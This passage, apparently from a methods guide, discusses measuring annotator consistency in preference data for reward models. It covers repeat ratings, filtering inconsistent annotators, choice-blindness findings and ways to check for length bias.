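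In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of answers on a five-point scale and saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed. Each repeat rating was within one point of the first. Different annotators agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.47 for the overall rating. Because people can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other, a team that wants to measure carelessness has to repeat items with the same person. The study also included pairs of identical answers, which help identify annotators who see differences that don't exist.

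A simple measure of noise in ratings is the average gap between a person's first and second scores for the same item, which *Contrastive ESA* (2026) uses for translations. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even qualified people often contradicted themselves when judging complex, high-quality answers. Some of their preferences were circular, with answer A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

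### Removing inconsistent annotators

A team that has measured consistency will be tempted to drop its least consistent annotators. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many annotations don't express a preference, and that developers should check for this before combining the annotations. Their best evidence comes from exchanges in PRISM that the same person happened to rate more than once. In 44 cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

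In another dataset, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Filtering out the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict of harmful or harmless on 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on a 100-point scale. Keeping the inconsistent annotators made the combined judgment more permissive, whereas errors from mere carelessness might be expected to cancel out.

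That is a large effect, but Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency without repeat judgments. They grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and called people inconsistent if their ratings varied a lot within a theme compared with their ratings in general. Someone who separates mild requests about self-harm from severe ones could look inconsistent by this measure, while someone who marks the whole theme as harmful would look reliable. The difference in average ratings may therefore be partly a difference between annotators who make finer distinctions and those who are stricter.

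The flipped verdicts also come from simulated panels of five, and verdicts from such small panels flip easily. An appendix reports that verdicts changed on 17 requests when the panels included only the more consistent half, and on 11 when they included only the less consistent half. Any filter changes some labels, but that doesn't show the new labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that training a reward model on them improves it.

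They recommend that repeats make up 5% to 8% of each person's items, with 15 to 20 repeats per person, each placed at least 20 items after the original. In their example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Twenty repeats are too few to rank individuals precisely, since a person who agrees with themselves 70% of the time could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%. But they are enough to identify the least consistent annotators and, when pooled across annotators, to compare formats.

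Before dropping any annotators, the team should fit the regression with and without them. If the weights hardly change, filtering has only reduced noise. If the weight of completeness falls, the filter has removed people who noticed omissions.

### Unnoticed or unimportant

A weight near zero may mean that annotators missed the planted error, saw it without knowing how bad it was, or judged it unimportant. The regression can't distinguish these causes, so the team has to ask the annotators.

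Its questions should be about the last item in the session, because asking about errors would make annotators more alert to them in any items that followed. The first can be an open question about whether anything was wrong or missing. The second can be Hsee's question about how clear an idea people have of what is good, on his four-point scale. Hsee and colleagues report that he asked it only after the students had named a price, so it couldn't influence the price. For the kettle, the question might be how clear an idea the annotator has of which steps a complete answer should include.

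| Noticed the difference? | Clear idea of what is good? | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| **No** | Yes or no | Detection: annotators need evidence, expertise or time |
| **Yes** | No | Evaluability: annotators need a second answer or a standard |
| **Yes** | Yes | Priorities: annotators disagree with the designers, or something else outweighs the quality |

For an omission, a "no" in the first column can also mean that annotators lack a standard.

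People also tend to say they noticed something once somebody points it out. The team can estimate how often by asking about an error that wasn't there. If 60% claim to have noticed the real error and 20% claim to have noticed the imaginary one, the true figure is nearer to

(0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5

or half of the annotators.

The reasons annotators write down are weaker evidence. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people each chose between two AI answers 20 times. After some choices, a new page showed the answer they had chosen and asked why they had picked it. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead. In 91% of these 200 cases, the participant didn't object.

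One participant judged two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked the one that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other explanation, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments had found it with photographs of faces. But most of the other explanations were less damning. The table shows what the explanations referred to. Language models coded them, and the coding was checked by hand.

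| Content of the explanation | Share of swapped choices |
|---|---|
| **Says that this isn't the answer they chose** | 9.0% |
| **Fits the answer they really chose** | 34.5% |
| **Fits the answer they had rejected** | 21.0% |
| **Too vague to tell, such as "Good response"** | 35.5% |

In about a third of the cases, people still gave reasons that matched their real choice. Some may have suspected a fault on the website and carried on, and 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps by the end. The page also showed only one answer, without its label, so participants couldn't look back, whereas annotation tools often keep both answers on screen.

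Wu concludes that annotators construct their preferences as they go, but failing to notice a swap doesn't mean that the original choice was arbitrary. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a fluent explanation doesn't prove the annotator read carefully or remembers why they chose. A team should therefore collect reasons while the annotator can see both answers, ask about particular details, and rely on the regression for the weights.

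Wu's experiments with reward models suggest another reason to test weights directly. Randomly swapping 30% of the training labels lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points but raised the correlation between an answer's length and its score from 0.16 to 0.29. A team that tracks only accuracy could miss that noisy labels have made its reward model rely more on length. To check, the team can have the reward model score the pilot's answers and fit the same regression to those scores.

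### Signs that a protocol is failing

Three patterns in the results deserve attention. Each has an innocent explanation that the team should rule out before it changes the protocol.

| Sign | Rule out first | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| **Many ties** | The answers really are equally good | Use a finer scale, or show a second answer |
| **Planted errors cost nothing** | The sample is too small to detect a cost | Provide source evidence or more time, or hire experts |
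| **The longer answer usually wins** | The longer answers contain more that users need | Match lengths in some pairs, have annotators score each answer before choosing, or correct for length afterwards |

Ties on ordinary answers are hard to interpret. When Yang and colleagues compared the lawyers' rubric scores one criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the rest, the better answer usually got more points, so the criteria measured something, but most didn't separate these particular answers. Planting the differences makes it clear what a tie means. The protocol is working if annotators tie on the reworded pairs, but it is losing information the developer wants if they often give the same rating to a kettle answer with the soak and one without it.

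For planted errors, the team should check the margin of error before drawing conclusions. A penalty of 0.1 points with a margin of 0.1 means annotators barely penalize the error, but if the margin is 0.8, the pilot was too small to tell. If the penalty is near zero, the team can choose a remedy based on whether annotators say they noticed the error. More time won't help those who noticed it and didn't mind, so the developer needs to give them clearer instructions or a separate score for correctness.

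The team can decide which answers count as longer by using Zhang and colleagues' ratio of one and a half, which *BA-DPO* (2026) also applies to word counts. It can then use the lawyers' method and make the better answer the longer one in half of the pairs and the shorter one in the rest. Suppose the better answer wins 66% of the time when it is longer and 56% when it is shorter. If length helps in one case as much as it hurts in the other, quality adds 11 percentage points to the 50% expected by chance, and length adds or subtracts 5. If the better answer instead wins only 40% of the time when it is shorter, quality adds 3 points and length adds or subtracts 13, so annotators are mostly rewarding length.

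After changing the protocol, the team should run the pilot again with new pairs and new annotators. Annotators who already know that the answers contain planted errors will look for them more carefully than they would in ordinary work.
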